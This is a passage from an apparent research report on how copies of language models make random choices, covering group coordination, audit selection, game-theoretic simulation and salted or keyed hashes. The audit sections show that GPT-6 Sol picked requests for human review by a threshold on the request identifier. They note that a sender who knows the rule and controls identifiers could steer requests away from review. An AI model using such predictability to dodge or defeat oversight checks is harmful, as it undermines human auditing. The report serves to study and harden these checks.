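| Shared identifier | GPT-6 Sol | < 0.001 | 0.057 | 0.153 | 0.211 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | < 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.138 | 0.192 |
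| | GPT-6 Luna | < 0.001 | 0.057 | 0.034 | 0.092 |
| Private UUIDv7s | GPT-6 Sol | 0.375 | 0.013 | −0.002 | 0.385 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.351 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.368 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 0.008 | 0.059 | −0.007 | 0.060 |

When copies shared an identifier, there was almost no bias, and most of the loss for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini came from covariance. Copies that always agree and participate a third of the time would have a covariance part of 0.167, so these two models were not far from perfect agreement. GPT-6 Luna's covariance part was about a fifth of that value.

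With UUIDv7s, squared bias made up 97% of GPT-6 Sol's loss and 95% of Gemini's. The covariance was close to zero even though most groups were unanimous, because copies that nearly always participate hardly vary. Unanimity is therefore a poor measure of correlation unless one compares it with how often independent copies would be unanimous at the same participation rate.

The negative covariances for private identifiers are probably due to chance. The copies could not see each other's identifiers, so they could not deliberately choose differently from one another. All three models also received the same set of identifiers.

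An operator could correct the bias from UUIDv7s by getting the copies to participate less often. This would only partly fix the problem with a shared identifier, because copies that always make the same choice cannot get below a loss of 0.111.

### Why the forecast for counters failed

The forecast based on study 1 was badly wrong about counters. It read the values 1 to 4 as 128-bit numbers, which made them practically zero, so it predicted that GPT-6 Sol and Gemini would participate almost every time, with losses of 0.37 and 0.34. The actual losses were 0.075 and 0.043. The simpler forecast, which ignored the values, was much more accurate.

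GPT-6 Sol's choices depended heavily on the counter. Copy 1 participated in 92% of groups, copy 2 in 2%, copy 3 in all of them and copy 4 in 34%. The model seems to have treated the counters as small whole numbers. Of the 138 reasoning summaries it returned in this condition, 88% mentioned remainders or divisibility. The threshold rule has no clear meaning for counters, which may be why the model changed its method.

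Under a strict remainder rule, only copy 3 would have participated, because 3 is the only number from 1 to 4 that is divisible by 3. The loss would have been 0.007, which is close to ideal. But in most of GPT-6 Sol's groups, copy 1 joined copy 3, and sometimes copy 4 did too. No fixed remainder rule explains this pattern, because 1 and 4 leave the same remainder when divided by 3.

A group can have a moderate loss even if its copies are not choosing at random. In these groups, copy 3 always participated and copy 2 almost never did. That is harmless if only the group's total matters, but not if each copy is supposed to participate a third of the time.

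### Should identical agents all abstain?

Gemini's refusal to participate without an identifier was not specific to study 2. In an earlier exploratory screen, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 896 answers without an identifier and never participated. Their reasoning summaries often contained the following argument:

1. Identical agents that receive identical prompts make identical choices.
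2. Either everyone participates, for a loss of 4/9, or nobody does, for a loss of 1/9.
3. Nobody participating is better, so each agent should abstain.

If the first step is true, the conclusion follows. Randomizing is then ruled out too, because the loss for copies that always agree is 1/9 + p/3, which is lowest at p = 0.

But the first step is wrong because copies that share a policy can still make different choices. Each copy has its own sampler noise, so a policy of participating with probability 1/3 can lead some copies to participate and others not to, and it would halve the loss to 0.056. Douglas Hofstadter's platonia dilemma illustrates the same point. Twenty people learn that one of them will win a fortune if exactly one sends a telegram. Nobody wins if they all make the same choice, but if each sends a telegram with probability 1/20, exactly one arrives 38% of the time.

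In defence of the argument, an agent can follow the better policy only if it can turn sampler noise into roughly the right odds, and many models do this badly. GPT-6 Sol partly managed it. Without an identifier, its copies participated 24% of the time and agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, which gave a loss of 0.067. GPT-6 Luna participated only 11% of the time and still had a loss of 0.076, well below the 0.111 that Gemini got by abstaining.

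The argument is also self-fulfilling, because copies that accept it all abstain and so make identical choices. A private identifier breaks this circle by making the prompts differ, and Gemini participated 30% of the time when it had one. In the shared-identifier condition, however, the copies could not know that the others had the same identifier, and the field name `agent_id` suggested that each had its own.

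### Changing the label and the instructions

Study 6 tested whether the field name `agent_id` mattered. Ezaki and colleagues gave single copies the 64 identifiers from study 1 again, with small changes to the prompt. Renaming the field to `record_id` reduced the threshold effect from 0.84 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Sol and from 0.94 to 0.25 for Gemini. Removing the closing words "based on the information available" made little difference.

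One possible reason is that several agents may be looking at the same record. When the researchers made both changes together, 24% of GPT-6 Sol's summaries mentioned a shared or identical record, identifier, prompt or input. None of the 73 summaries with `agent_id` did.

Another 32 groups combined both changes, so they could not isolate the effect of the label. Sharing the identifier raised GPT-6 Sol's loss by 0.043 and had no clear effect on Gemini's. Four of the eight predictions for study 6 failed, mostly because the models used the identifier less than expected.

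Study 7 therefore changed one thing at a time, using all 64 groups from study 2 and mixing the conditions in a single run. Where the prompts were the same as in study 2, 91% to 96% of answers matched the earlier ones, compared with 54% to 57% for independent draws. The models' responses to the same prompts were stable over the two days between the studies.

| Prompt | Added loss from sharing, GPT-6 Sol | Added loss from sharing, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
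|---|---|---|
| Identifier named `agent_id` | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Identifier named `record_id` | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| `agent_id`, with an instruction to choose independently | 0.12 | 0.06 |

With the `record_id` label, sharing inputs still raised GPT-6 Sol's loss from 0.055 to 0.149, and 59% of its groups were unanimous, compared with 19% for independent copies. Sharing added almost nothing to Gemini's loss, but this result looks better than it is because the model mostly stopped participating. At its participation rate of 7%, the expected loss would be 0.086 if the copies chose independently and 0.134 if they always agreed, both higher than for independent draws at the target rate.

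The field's label also affected the bias from UUIDv7s. GPT-6 Sol participated 93% of the time when the field was `agent_id` and 54% when it was `record_id`. For Gemini, the rates were 96% and 16%. Neither label produced a participation rate of one third in either model. A developer who renamed a field for unrelated reasons could change the agents' behaviour without noticing.

Another condition gave each copy its own `agent_id` and a `record_id` shared by the group. Copies of both models used their own `agent_id`, with threshold effects of 0.76 and 0.72, and the loss stayed close to that of groups with only private identifiers. So for these two models, a shared record does little harm if each copy also has its own random identifier.

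The remaining conditions told the agents to participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. With private identifiers, this instruction weakened GPT-6 Sol's threshold effect from 0.92 to 0.67, and Gemini's effect was 0.38. With a shared identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent copies participating at the observed rates. The 40% figure corresponds to a participation rate of only about 20%, so part of Gemini's improvement came from participating less.

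The instruction may have led the models to rely more on sampler noise, but it was also part of the shared input. It may have backfired when there was no identifier. GPT-6 Sol participated in 3% of its answers with the instruction, compared with 24% without it in study 2.

These experiments tested only groups of four copies of the same model. Each study was a single run, usually with one wording of the prompt, and the agents had no tools or history. The models are closed, and most have no dated version, so their developers could change them without changing the name. Ezaki and colleagues used only two models to test the new label and the instruction to choose independently, and they never combined the two changes.

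### Copies that need to differ in other tasks

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 mostly older models answered open questions such as "name a city". Each model was told that it would earn a reward either for matching another player's answer or for differing from it. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time when trying to match and 27% when trying to differ. For pairs of humans, the figures were 31% and 4%.

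The models could have differed more often than they did. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list 100 answers and then pick one at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy had little effect on average, although it did help non-reasoning models differ.

When they needed to differ, pairs of different models agreed in 9% of cases, so mixing models helped here. Mixing may help little when the models apply the same rule to the same number, as GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models did in study 1.

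In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of 13 models in games without communication and told each copy that the other players were running the same model. They scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. In the two-player games, most models did well when both players gained by choosing the same action. Games that rewarded choosing different actions were the hardest, and several open models scored below −0.5 in them.

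Poor sampling cannot explain these low scores, because the two-player agents stated probabilities and the researchers calculated the expected payoff from them. In a simple two-action game that pays 1 for differing and −1 for matching, two copies that both answer "50% each" score 0. If they score −0.5, they differ only a quarter of the time, so both must put most of their probability on the same action.

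The two commercial models did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that rewarded different actions. In the simple two-action game, a score of 0.86 would mean that the copies chose different actions 93% of the time. Two copies that draw from the same distribution cannot differ more than half the time, so these copies must have had some difference to use. Sinishaw and colleagues describe the copies' information as symmetric, but the protocol ran them as Player 1 and Player 2, and such labels would be enough to distinguish them. In team games with four to six agents and three actions, most open models scored below 0. The researchers left the commercial models out of these games because of the cost.

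### A difference is useful only with a shared rule

Player numbers do not always help, however. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of an open model had to collect eight balls in at most ten steps, and if both reached for the same ball, neither got anything. At temperature 0, the copies never finished, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Both picked the same ball, collided, and revised their choices in the same way.

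Random choices would have worked only some of the time. Yuan and colleagues prove that if N copies draw independently from one distribution over K targets, the probability that they all pick different targets is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

Two copies choosing from eight balls have at most a 7/8 chance of picking different ones. They need at least four steps to finish, with two fewer balls each time, so their chance of finishing without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. This bound holds for any model, prompt or temperature, as long as the copies choose from the same distribution.

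The labels became useful when the prompt had each copy derive a division of labour from the scene and then take the part that belonged to its role. This raised the success rate to 99% across three versions of the task. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning with the same labels succeeded in 41% of episodes.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) supplied such a rule directly. The benchmark uses the dining philosophers problem, a standard computer science puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at the same moment, nobody can eat, which is a deadlock.

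With the default prompt, copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, deadlocked in 90% of 30 episodes. The other four language models deadlocked in 25% to 77%, while a program that picked legal actions at random deadlocked in 13%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then told Gemini's copies to reach for the right fork first if their seat number was even and the left fork first if it was odd. None of the 20 episodes with this rule ended in deadlock, although with so few episodes the true rate could be as high as 16%.

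The rule works because it makes some neighbours reach for the same fork. With five seats, this happens to two pairs. One agent in each pair gets no fork, so two forks stay on the table and another agent can pick up a second one.

This rule resembles a remainder rule applied to a counter. In study 2, GPT-6 Sol's groups also had distinct counters but no agreed rule for using them.

Randomness also prevented deadlocks. When a prompt told the agents to vary their timing, sometimes waiting a turn or two before reaching for a fork, there were again none in 20 episodes. But the agents ate only 0.28 meals per time step, compared with 0.73 under the rule based on seat numbers. Three rounds of messages before each action also prevented deadlocks, while a single round left the deadlock rate at 87%.

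A group can also combine shared randomness with distinct labels. Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, point out that shared randomness alone gives every identical agent the same value, but that agents with labels can use it to take different roles. They can all read the same random ordering, and each can take the place matching its label. In the group task, four copies, each given a different number from 1 to 4, could use a shared identifier to choose which copy participates. The participant would vary with the identifier, and the loss would always be 0.007.

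Copies without labels can create them by drawing random numbers and sharing the numbers with each other. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) describes a neural network that ranks agents by their random numbers at every step. In a game where two agents had to choose opposite actions, the network succeeded every time, while versions without the ranking stayed near 50%. In study 2, each copy saw only its own random number, so the group could do no better than independent draws. If all four copies had seen all four numbers, the one with the lowest could have participated alone.

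## Who can predict the choice

How predictable a copy's choice is depends on what the observer knows. Even if copies choose independently, anyone who knows a copy's identifier and the rule it uses can predict its choice.

### Four observers

An observer who knows only the target rate q does best by always guessing the more likely result, which is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. If the target is to review 1% of requests, this guess is right 99% of the time, but it is little use in an audit because it never identifies a request that will be reviewed. For rare actions, a better measure is the share of the observer's "will be reviewed" predictions that are correct.

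| What the observer has | Correct guesses, target 1/3 | Correct guesses, target 1% | Correct when naming a request for review, target 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target rate only | 67% | 99% | 1% |
| The identifier, but not the rule | 67% at first | 99% at first | 1% at first |
| The identifier and the rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The rule and control of the identifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the agent follows its rule exactly. Someone who controls the identifier can determine the result, but can predict it no better than someone who knows the rule and reads the identifier.

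An observer who can see the identifiers but doesn't know the rule has no advantage at first, but can learn from past choices. For example, the agent might follow either the threshold rule or the remainder rule. At a target probability of 1/3, the two rules disagree on 4/9 of random identifiers, so the chance that both still fit after eight choices is (5/9)⁸, or 0.9%. At a target of 1%, they disagree on only about 2% of identifiers, so ruling one out with the same confidence takes about 230 choices.

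Sampler noise limits how accurately even an observer who knows the rule can predict the choice. The observer's best guess is right with probability equal to the larger of p(x) and 1 − p(x), where p(x) is again the probability that the agent acts on input x. For the agent that acts with probability 0.9 on the lowest third of identifiers and 0.05 on the rest, the best guess is right 93% of the time on average.

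An observer who can run the same model on the same prompt doesn't need to know the rule. For this agent, copying the answer from one run would be right 88% of the time, because the noise now affects the prediction as well as the agent. Taking the majority answer from many runs raises the accuracy to close to 93%.

### Why a long identifier does not help

The 122 random bits of a UUIDv4 are unpredictable only to someone who has not seen it, and that person has one chance in 5 × 10³⁶ of guessing them. Given the identifier, a choice that an agent derives from it by a fixed rule has a min-entropy of 0, however many random bits the identifier contains.

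Hashing the identifier first with a well-known function doesn't change this, because the reader can compute the hash too. The results may look irregular, but that doesn't make them unpredictable. *Randomness Requirements for Security* (Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker, 2005), an Internet best-practice document also known as RFC 4086, gives two examples of the difference. Encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a strong cipher and a constant key produces output with excellent statistical properties, but anyone with the key can predict it. Die rolls stored as text would do badly in statistical tests because only six characters ever appear, yet nobody can predict the next roll.

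They conclude that statistical tests do not show whether something is predictable. The same applies to tests of an agent's record of choices.

### An audit with a stated policy

Most versions of the group task did not ask for a random choice, so the models were arguably free to use the identifier. Ezaki and colleagues therefore also gave agents an explicit audit policy, which was to "route approximately 1% of requests to human review for quality auditing". The agents had to select these requests "at random, independently of their content" and approve all others automatically. Each agent saw one request, consisting of an identifier and a one-sentence summary, such as a customer asking whether a product came in a larger size. It had to answer "review" or "auto" and could not see other requests or communicate with other agents.

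The four models tested were GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, all with reasoning on. The requests were synthetic, and nobody reviewed the ones the models selected.

When the target is 1%, a few dozen ordinary requests would reveal almost nothing about a rule, because probably none of their identifiers would trigger it. Study 4 therefore used 48 requests with designed identifiers. In one version, half of the UUIDv4s were in the lowest 1% of the range. In another, the requests had sequential numbers, half of them divisible by 100.

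Without an identifier in the prompt, the four models selected no requests in 384 answers. When the prompt included identifiers but no random number, they selected requests 78 times. Every selected request had either a UUIDv4 below the target or a request number divisible by 100 (by 200 when the target was 0.5%). GPT-6 Sol made most of these selections. At the 1% target, it selected 20 of the 24 requests with low UUIDv4s and none of the other 24. When the target dropped to 0.5%, its threshold dropped too.

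The designed identifiers could show a rule but not how often the models would select requests in practice. Study 5 measured this with 1,008 different requests that had ordinary random UUIDv4s, and study 7 repeated the test for GPT-6 Sol with 1,008 new requests. The table gives GPT-6 Sol's selections at the 1% target.

| Requests | Value fraction below 1% | Last 16 bits below 1% of their range | All others |
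|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4, designed | 20 of 24 | – | 0 of 24 |
| Study 5, ordinary | 5 of 6 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 989 |
| Study 7, designed | 41 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Study 7, ordinary | 17 of 18 | – | 0 of 990 |

(A dash means that the researchers did not count these requests separately.)

GPT-6 Sol selected requests at about the rate the policy required. It selected 0.9% of the ordinary requests in study 5 and 1.7% in study 7, or 1.3% overall. The rate in study 7 is a little high because 18 of the random identifiers happened to fall below 1%, compared with a typical ten or so. A fair lottery with a 1% chance of selecting each request would select 17 or more of 1,008 requests about 3% of the time.

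The choices were almost completely predictable. In the ordinary part of study 7, an observer who knew the threshold rule would have predicted 1,007 of the 1,008 choices correctly. Always guessing "auto" would have been right 991 times, but it would not have identified any of the requests that went to review. With the rule, 17 of the observer's 18 predictions of review would have been correct, compared with about one in sixty if the observer had picked requests at random.

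An observer could also have predicted most choices from a model's earlier answers, without knowing any rule. Study 6 repeated the 48 designed UUIDv4 requests from study 4, and each model gave the same answer as before to at least 44 of them. For GPT-6 Sol, independent draws at its selection rate would have matched only about 50% of the time. Removing the words "independently of their content" from the policy did not change its selections.

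A sender who knew the rule and controlled the identifiers could keep requests out of review while the overall review rate still looked right. The experiments did not include a sender who tried this.

### Models that almost never selected anything

The other three models had a different problem, which was that they selected too few requests for review. About ten of the 1,008 requests in study 5 should have gone to review, but GPT-6 Luna selected four, Claude Sonnet 5 two and Gemini 3.8 Flash none. A fair lottery would select four or fewer in about 3% of audits, two or fewer in about one in 400, and none in about one in 25,000.

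The reasoning summaries suggest a cause. A statement that "auto" was the default or the most likely answer appeared in 95% of the summaries that Gemini returned for these requests, 52% of Claude's and only 1% of GPT-6 Sol's. Most of the models in Foster's tests of stated probabilities also chose the likelier option every time. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, since "auto" is right for 99 requests in 100, but an agent that reasons this way about every request never audits anything. About a fifth of Claude's summaries also included a statement that Claude had no true source of randomness.

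An agent that never selects anything is the easiest to predict. Its failure is also the easiest to notice, because anyone who counts the reviews will find none. Counting is not enough to find the problem with GPT-6 Sol's selections, which have to be compared with the identifiers.

The few requests these models selected were not random either. In study 4, Gemini, GPT-6 Luna and Claude made 22 selections when they first saw each prompt, and all 22 matched the threshold or divisibility rule. If the identifiers had played no part, the probability of this would be about six in a billion.

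Forbidding the agent to use the identifier did not produce unpredictable choices in Study 4. With an added instruction not to use the request ID or any other field, no model selected any of its 96 requests. The instruction removed the predictable source of variation, and the models did not replace it with another.

### A rule that did not hold up

Four of GPT-6 Sol's nine selections in study 5 had identifiers above the threshold. After looking at the data, Ezaki and colleagues noticed that the last 16 bits of all four were in the lowest 1% of their range. Only 13 identifiers above the threshold had this feature, so it seemed to be a second rule.

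Study 7 tested the rule that GPT-6 Sol selects requests with low final bits for review, using requests designed for the purpose, and the rule failed. The model selected only 3 of the 48 requests with low final bits, so an observer who trusted the rule would have wrongly expected a review in the other 45. It selected none of the 48 requests that had neither low final bits nor low leading digits, a difference too small to rule out chance. It selected 41 of the 48 with low leading digits.

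The second rule may still apply to other formats. In study 5, GPT-6 Sol also received hyphenated UUIDv7s with deliberately chosen endings. It selected 27 of the 48 requests in which the UUID's last 16 bits were in the lowest 0.5% of their range, and 4 of the other 48. Study 7 used only UUIDv4s, so it did not retest this pattern.

When the same kind of identifier had no hyphens, GPT-6 Sol again used the leading digits, which depend on the date. With UUIDv7s from the day of the study, it selected 37 of 48 requests at a target of 1% and none at 0.5%, as the threshold rule predicts. Anyone who knows the format of such an identifier and roughly when the system created it can predict the result without seeing it.

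The researchers also mispredicted the effect of some formats. Based on the group task, they expected GPT-6 Sol and Gemini to select too many requests with hyphenated UUIDv7s in study 4, but neither selected any. Predicting an agent's choice from outside therefore requires tests with the actual prompt and format, which are cheap for someone who can run the model. The researchers report that all 84,579 of their requests cost at most $265 in total, or about a third of a cent each.

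### The patrol game with a public hash

An audit may have nobody trying to avoid it, but the four-server patrol game of Gu and colleagues always has an attacker. The models' uneven choices would let that attacker succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if they chose each server with equal probability.

Suppose the agent fixes this by hashing the request's identifier, dividing the hash by 4 and inspecting the server that matches the remainder. If the identifiers are random, each server gets a quarter of the inspections. An attacker who knows only these frequencies again succeeds 75% of the time, the same as if the agent had chosen servers truly at random.

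If the attacker can read the identifier and knows the hash function, they can compute which server the agent will inspect and attack one of the other three, so the attack always succeeds. Although the agent inspects all four servers equally often, it does slightly worse against this attacker than the biased models did against an attacker who knew only their habits.

The general formula replaces the overall frequencies with the probabilities for each input. If pᵢ(x) is the probability of inspecting server i on input x, the success rate is

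1 − (average over x of the smallest pᵢ(x))

With the public hash, three of the four probabilities are always 0, so the smallest is 0 and the success rate is 1. Some sampler noise lowers the success rate only slightly. If the agent follows the hash 90% of the time and otherwise picks a server uniformly at random, the smallest probability is 0.1/4 = 0.025, and the attack still succeeds 97.5% of the time.

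An opponent who can compute the seed can therefore predict a pseudo-random choice. Even odds protect the servers only if the options are still equally likely given everything the attacker can see.

### Simulating an agent with and without its randomness

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study such opponents in general. In their games, one player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to simulate the other, for example by running its source code, and learn exactly what the other will do. They assume that the simulated agent either cannot tell that it is being simulated or cannot react to it.

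The simulator pays for a prediction only if the information is worth the cost. The information's value is the simulator's average payoff when it knows the other player's action, minus the best average payoff it could get without knowing. In the patrol game with a public hash, this is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If a successful attack is worth $1,000 to the attacker, a prediction is worth up to $250 per attack. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that in games of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation benefits only the simulator.

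That result assumes that the simulation also reproduces the agent's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a weaker simulator, who learns the agent's probabilities but not the result of its draw. In the paper's example, a robot playing rock-paper-scissors uses a hidden random number generator to play each move a third of the time. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help the weaker simulator, but a simulator who can also predict the generator's output wins every game.

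If the robot's owner instead picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, even the weaker simulator wins every time, because the random choice is made before the simulation begins. An opponent who can read a context-derived seed has the same advantage. The seed's value is fixed by the time the opponent runs the model, even if the system generated the identifier randomly.

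### When being predictable is useful

Predictability can sometimes help an agent. In a trust game from the 2023 paper, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses everything and the company takes $150,000. If Alice cannot simulate the AI, the company does better by defecting, so she declines and neither side gains anything.

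If Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do, there is an equilibrium in which both she and the company do better. The company makes its AI defect only 7% of the time. Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

This no longer works if the AI's randomness is hidden and a simulation reveals only the odds that it will cooperate. The company could then deploy an AI that cooperates just over 80% of the time. The break-even point is 80% (0.8 × $25,000 = 0.2 × $100,000), so once Alice has paid for the simulation, trusting the AI is still slightly better than walking away. But her expected gain would be close to zero, too little to recover the simulation's $7,000 cost, so she would not simulate. The 2024 paper proves that simulating only the odds cannot produce an equilibrium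 that is better for both players in a trust game of this kind. It can help if Alice has more options, such as a smaller and safer investment.

In another example from that paper, hidden randomness makes cooperation possible. After working with Alice, Bob has to keep his profits in an account with a password. If Alice could simulate him exactly, including his random choices, she would learn the password and take the money, so he would refuse to work with her. A randomly generated password stays safe if the simulation reveals only the probabilities of his choices.

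Anyone who knows an agent's rule and can see the identifier it uses can easily work out the agent's choice in advance. This may help in a task that depends on trust, but it makes the agent poorly suited to tasks that depend on secrecy or surprise.

### Private information as randomness

An agent can be unpredictable without using a random device. In a game equilibrium with random choices, each player is indifferent between the options, so it was long a puzzle why anyone would choose them at exactly the right odds. *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (Harsanyi, 1973) answers this by explaining random choice as a response to private information.

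In Harsanyi's account of mixed-strategy equilibrium, each player takes the option that is best at the moment rather than randomizing. Each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons the other players cannot see, so the choices look random to them, with odds close to those of the equilibrium.

For example, suppose a company that audits requests saves $100 whenever it reviews a dishonest one. A review costs between $9 and $11 depending on how busy the reviewers are, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows the current cost. A dishonest sender gains $10 if nobody reviews the request and loses $90 otherwise. The sender therefore breaks even on average if the company reviews one request in ten, since 0.9 × $10 = 0.1 × $90.

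If 9.2% of requests are dishonest, a review saves $9.20 on average, so the company reviews whenever the cost is below $9.20. Costs that low make up the lowest tenth of the range, so the company reviews one request in ten. The company never chooses at random, but the sender faces a 10% risk of review and cannot tell which requests will be reviewed. As the range of costs narrows around $10, the share of dishonest requests approaches 10%, the equilibrium share when a review always costs exactly $10. Small private differences in what senders gain from cheating would explain their apparently random behaviour in the same way.

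The company follows a threshold rule, as GPT-6 Sol did, but the sender cannot see the number the company compares with the threshold. If the current cost were public, senders would cheat whenever it was above $9.20 and would never face a review.

*Purification and Independence* (Greinecker and Podczeck, 2013) shows that private information that is spread out enough can contain randomization devices that don't affect anyone's payoff. Players can use these devices to carry out mixed strategies as deterministic functions of what they know. A random identifier that only the agent can see would be such a device. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* shows that, under fairly weak conditions on who knows what, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a fixed rule without appreciably changing anyone's expected payoff, whatever strategies the others use.

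A deterministic rule can serve as well as dice if its input varies enough and the opponent cannot see or infer it. The input only has to stay private until the opponent can no longer act on it. For example, if a company's server assigns a random identifier after a sender has irrevocably submitted a request, the sender cannot tailor the request to the identifier. But an employee who sees the identifier before the decision on whether to audit the request can still foresee that decision.

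### Seeds that were easier to guess than they looked

Hiding an input is not enough if others can work it out. In the 1990s, for example, the Netscape web browser protected data such as credit card numbers by encrypting connections with a secret key, which it computed from a seed. Netscape did not publish the method, but Ian Goldberg and David Wagner reconstructed it from the program. They reported in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* (1996) that the seed in version 1.1 depended only on the time of day, the browser's process number and the process number of the program that had started it. The browser combined these using MD5, a public hash function.

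An attacker with an account on the same Unix machine could look up both process numbers and learn the time to within a second from network traffic. Only the microseconds were unknown, which left one million possible seeds. Each seed determined both the key and a second value that the browser sent unencrypted, so the attacker could identify the right seed by checking which one produced that value. Testing all one million took about 25 seconds on a workstation of the time.

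An attacker without an account also had to guess the process numbers. Each had 15 bits, but the browser added them together with some of their bits overlapping, so they contributed at most 27 bits. With 20 bits for the microseconds, the key had at most 47 bits of randomness, although the American version of the browser was advertised as having 128-bit security. Other clues left even less to guess. For instance, a common mail program included its own process number in the messages it sent, which revealed roughly what numbers the machine was assigning.

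Netscape quickly released a new version that used more randomness. Philip Karlton of Netscape confirmed on the Cypherpunks mailing list in 1996 that the problem had been the seed. He said the program now gathered enough randomness at startup and reseeded its generator often while running.

Attackers had to search for the Netscape seed, which was meant to be secret. An agent that derives its choice from a request's identifier has less protection, because the sender may already know the identifier and then has only one value to test.

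Eastlake and colleagues warn that clocks and serial numbers, both of which agents are likely to find in their input, contain far fewer unpredictable bits than their specifications suggest. On some machines, a clock that should count microseconds may always return the same final digits. Some systems add one to a reading if the clock has not changed since the last one, so repeated readings form a simple sequence.

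Network card addresses are also partly predictable. Some parts take only a few values, and an attacker may be able to guess other parts from the card's approximate date of manufacture. A company that makes both computers and network cards will probably use its own cards, which further narrows the possible addresses.

They also say that outside events, such as the arrival times of network packets, can be a good source of randomness if nobody interferes with them. But they advise against trusting any input that an adversary can manipulate.

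## Salts, secret keys and supplied random numbers

A developer can change what an agent bases its random choices on. Two methods combine the identifier with other text and hash the result. Two others replace the identifier with new random material, which either the model or ordinary code generates. The methods differ in whether they provide calibration, independence or unpredictability, and each works only under certain conditions.

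### Salted hashes

Online experiments use the first method. A company testing three button colours wants to show each colour to a third of its users and to show returning users the same colour every time. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes PlanOut, a small programming language that Facebook used for such experiments. PlanOut puts the names of the experiment and the setting in front of the user's number and hashes the result with SHA-1, a public hash function. For user 42, the text could be `user_signup.my_exp.button_color.42`. Everything before the 42 is the salt, which gives the same user different results for different purposes.

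The last step takes a remainder or applies a threshold. To choose between 0 and 1 for user 4, an example in *Experimental Design with PlanOut* hashes `RandomExample1.x.4` and takes the remainder after division by 2. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) points out that the company does not need to store anyone's assignment, because the calculation always gives the same answer. Services written in different programming languages can each compute the assignment independently.

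Without a salt, separate experiments would interfere with each other. Suppose the company turned each user's number into a single value between 0 and 1 and used it to choose both the colour and the text of the button. Each third of the range would give a different colour, and the text would be "Sign up" below 0.8 and "Join now" above. "Join now" would then appear only in the third colour, so two of the six combinations would never occur. With a separate salt for each setting, a user's colour gives no information about the text.

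A salted hash would also fix some of the problems with an agent's own rules. A good hash depends on every digit, so UUIDv7s from the same millisecond get unrelated results if their random digits differ. Ticket numbers 30 apart would no longer always lead to the same choice.

The rate is accurate across many different identifiers, but not always across many requests. If an agent hashes customer numbers and one customer sends half of all requests, either all of those requests go to review or none do. Hashing request numbers instead avoids this.

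Copies that hash the same identifier with the same salt still make the same choice. A salt is also usually just a name rather than a secret, so anyone who knows it and the identifier can compute the result.

### Secret keys and copy numbers

A keyed hash adds a secret key, without which nobody can compute the result. The change is easiest to follow with a toy hash that is simple enough to calculate by hand:

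1. Start with 0.
2. For each number in a list, add it to the running value, cube the sum, and keep the remainder after division by 101.
3. Act if the final value is below 34, which is true of 34 of the 101 possible values, or 33.7%.

For request 42 and an audit salt of 7, the first step gives 7³ = 343, which leaves a remainder of 40 when divided by 101. Adding the request number gives 82, and 82³ = 551,368 leaves a remainder of 9, so the agent acts. With a salt of 8, used for some other purpose, the same steps give a final remainder of 85, so the agent does not act.

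The keyed version puts a secret number, 58, at the front of the list. The running values become 81, 25 and 86, so the agent does not act. A copy number goes at the end of the list. For copy 1 without the key, 9 + 1 = 10, and 10³ = 1,000, which leaves a remainder of 91.

| Request 42 | No copy number | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt 7 | 9 (acts) | 91 | 18 (acts) | 11 (acts) | 76 |
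| Key 58 and salt 7 | 86 | 84 | 25 (acts) | 90 | 83 |

Without copy numbers, all four copies act in the first row and none act in the second. The key hides the choice from outsiders but doesn't make the copies differ. In both rows, the copy numbers make them differ. These numbers must be unique, but they don't have to be secret or random.

PlanOut similarly lets the designer choose which identifiers to hash, and cases that differ only in an omitted identifier get the same result. Bakshy and colleagues describe an experiment that hides the comments under 5% of the stories in Facebook's News Feed. If the program hashes only the viewer's ID, 5% of users see every story without comments. If it hashes only the story's ID, 5% of stories lose their comments for everyone. If it hashes both, it makes a separate choice for each viewer and story.

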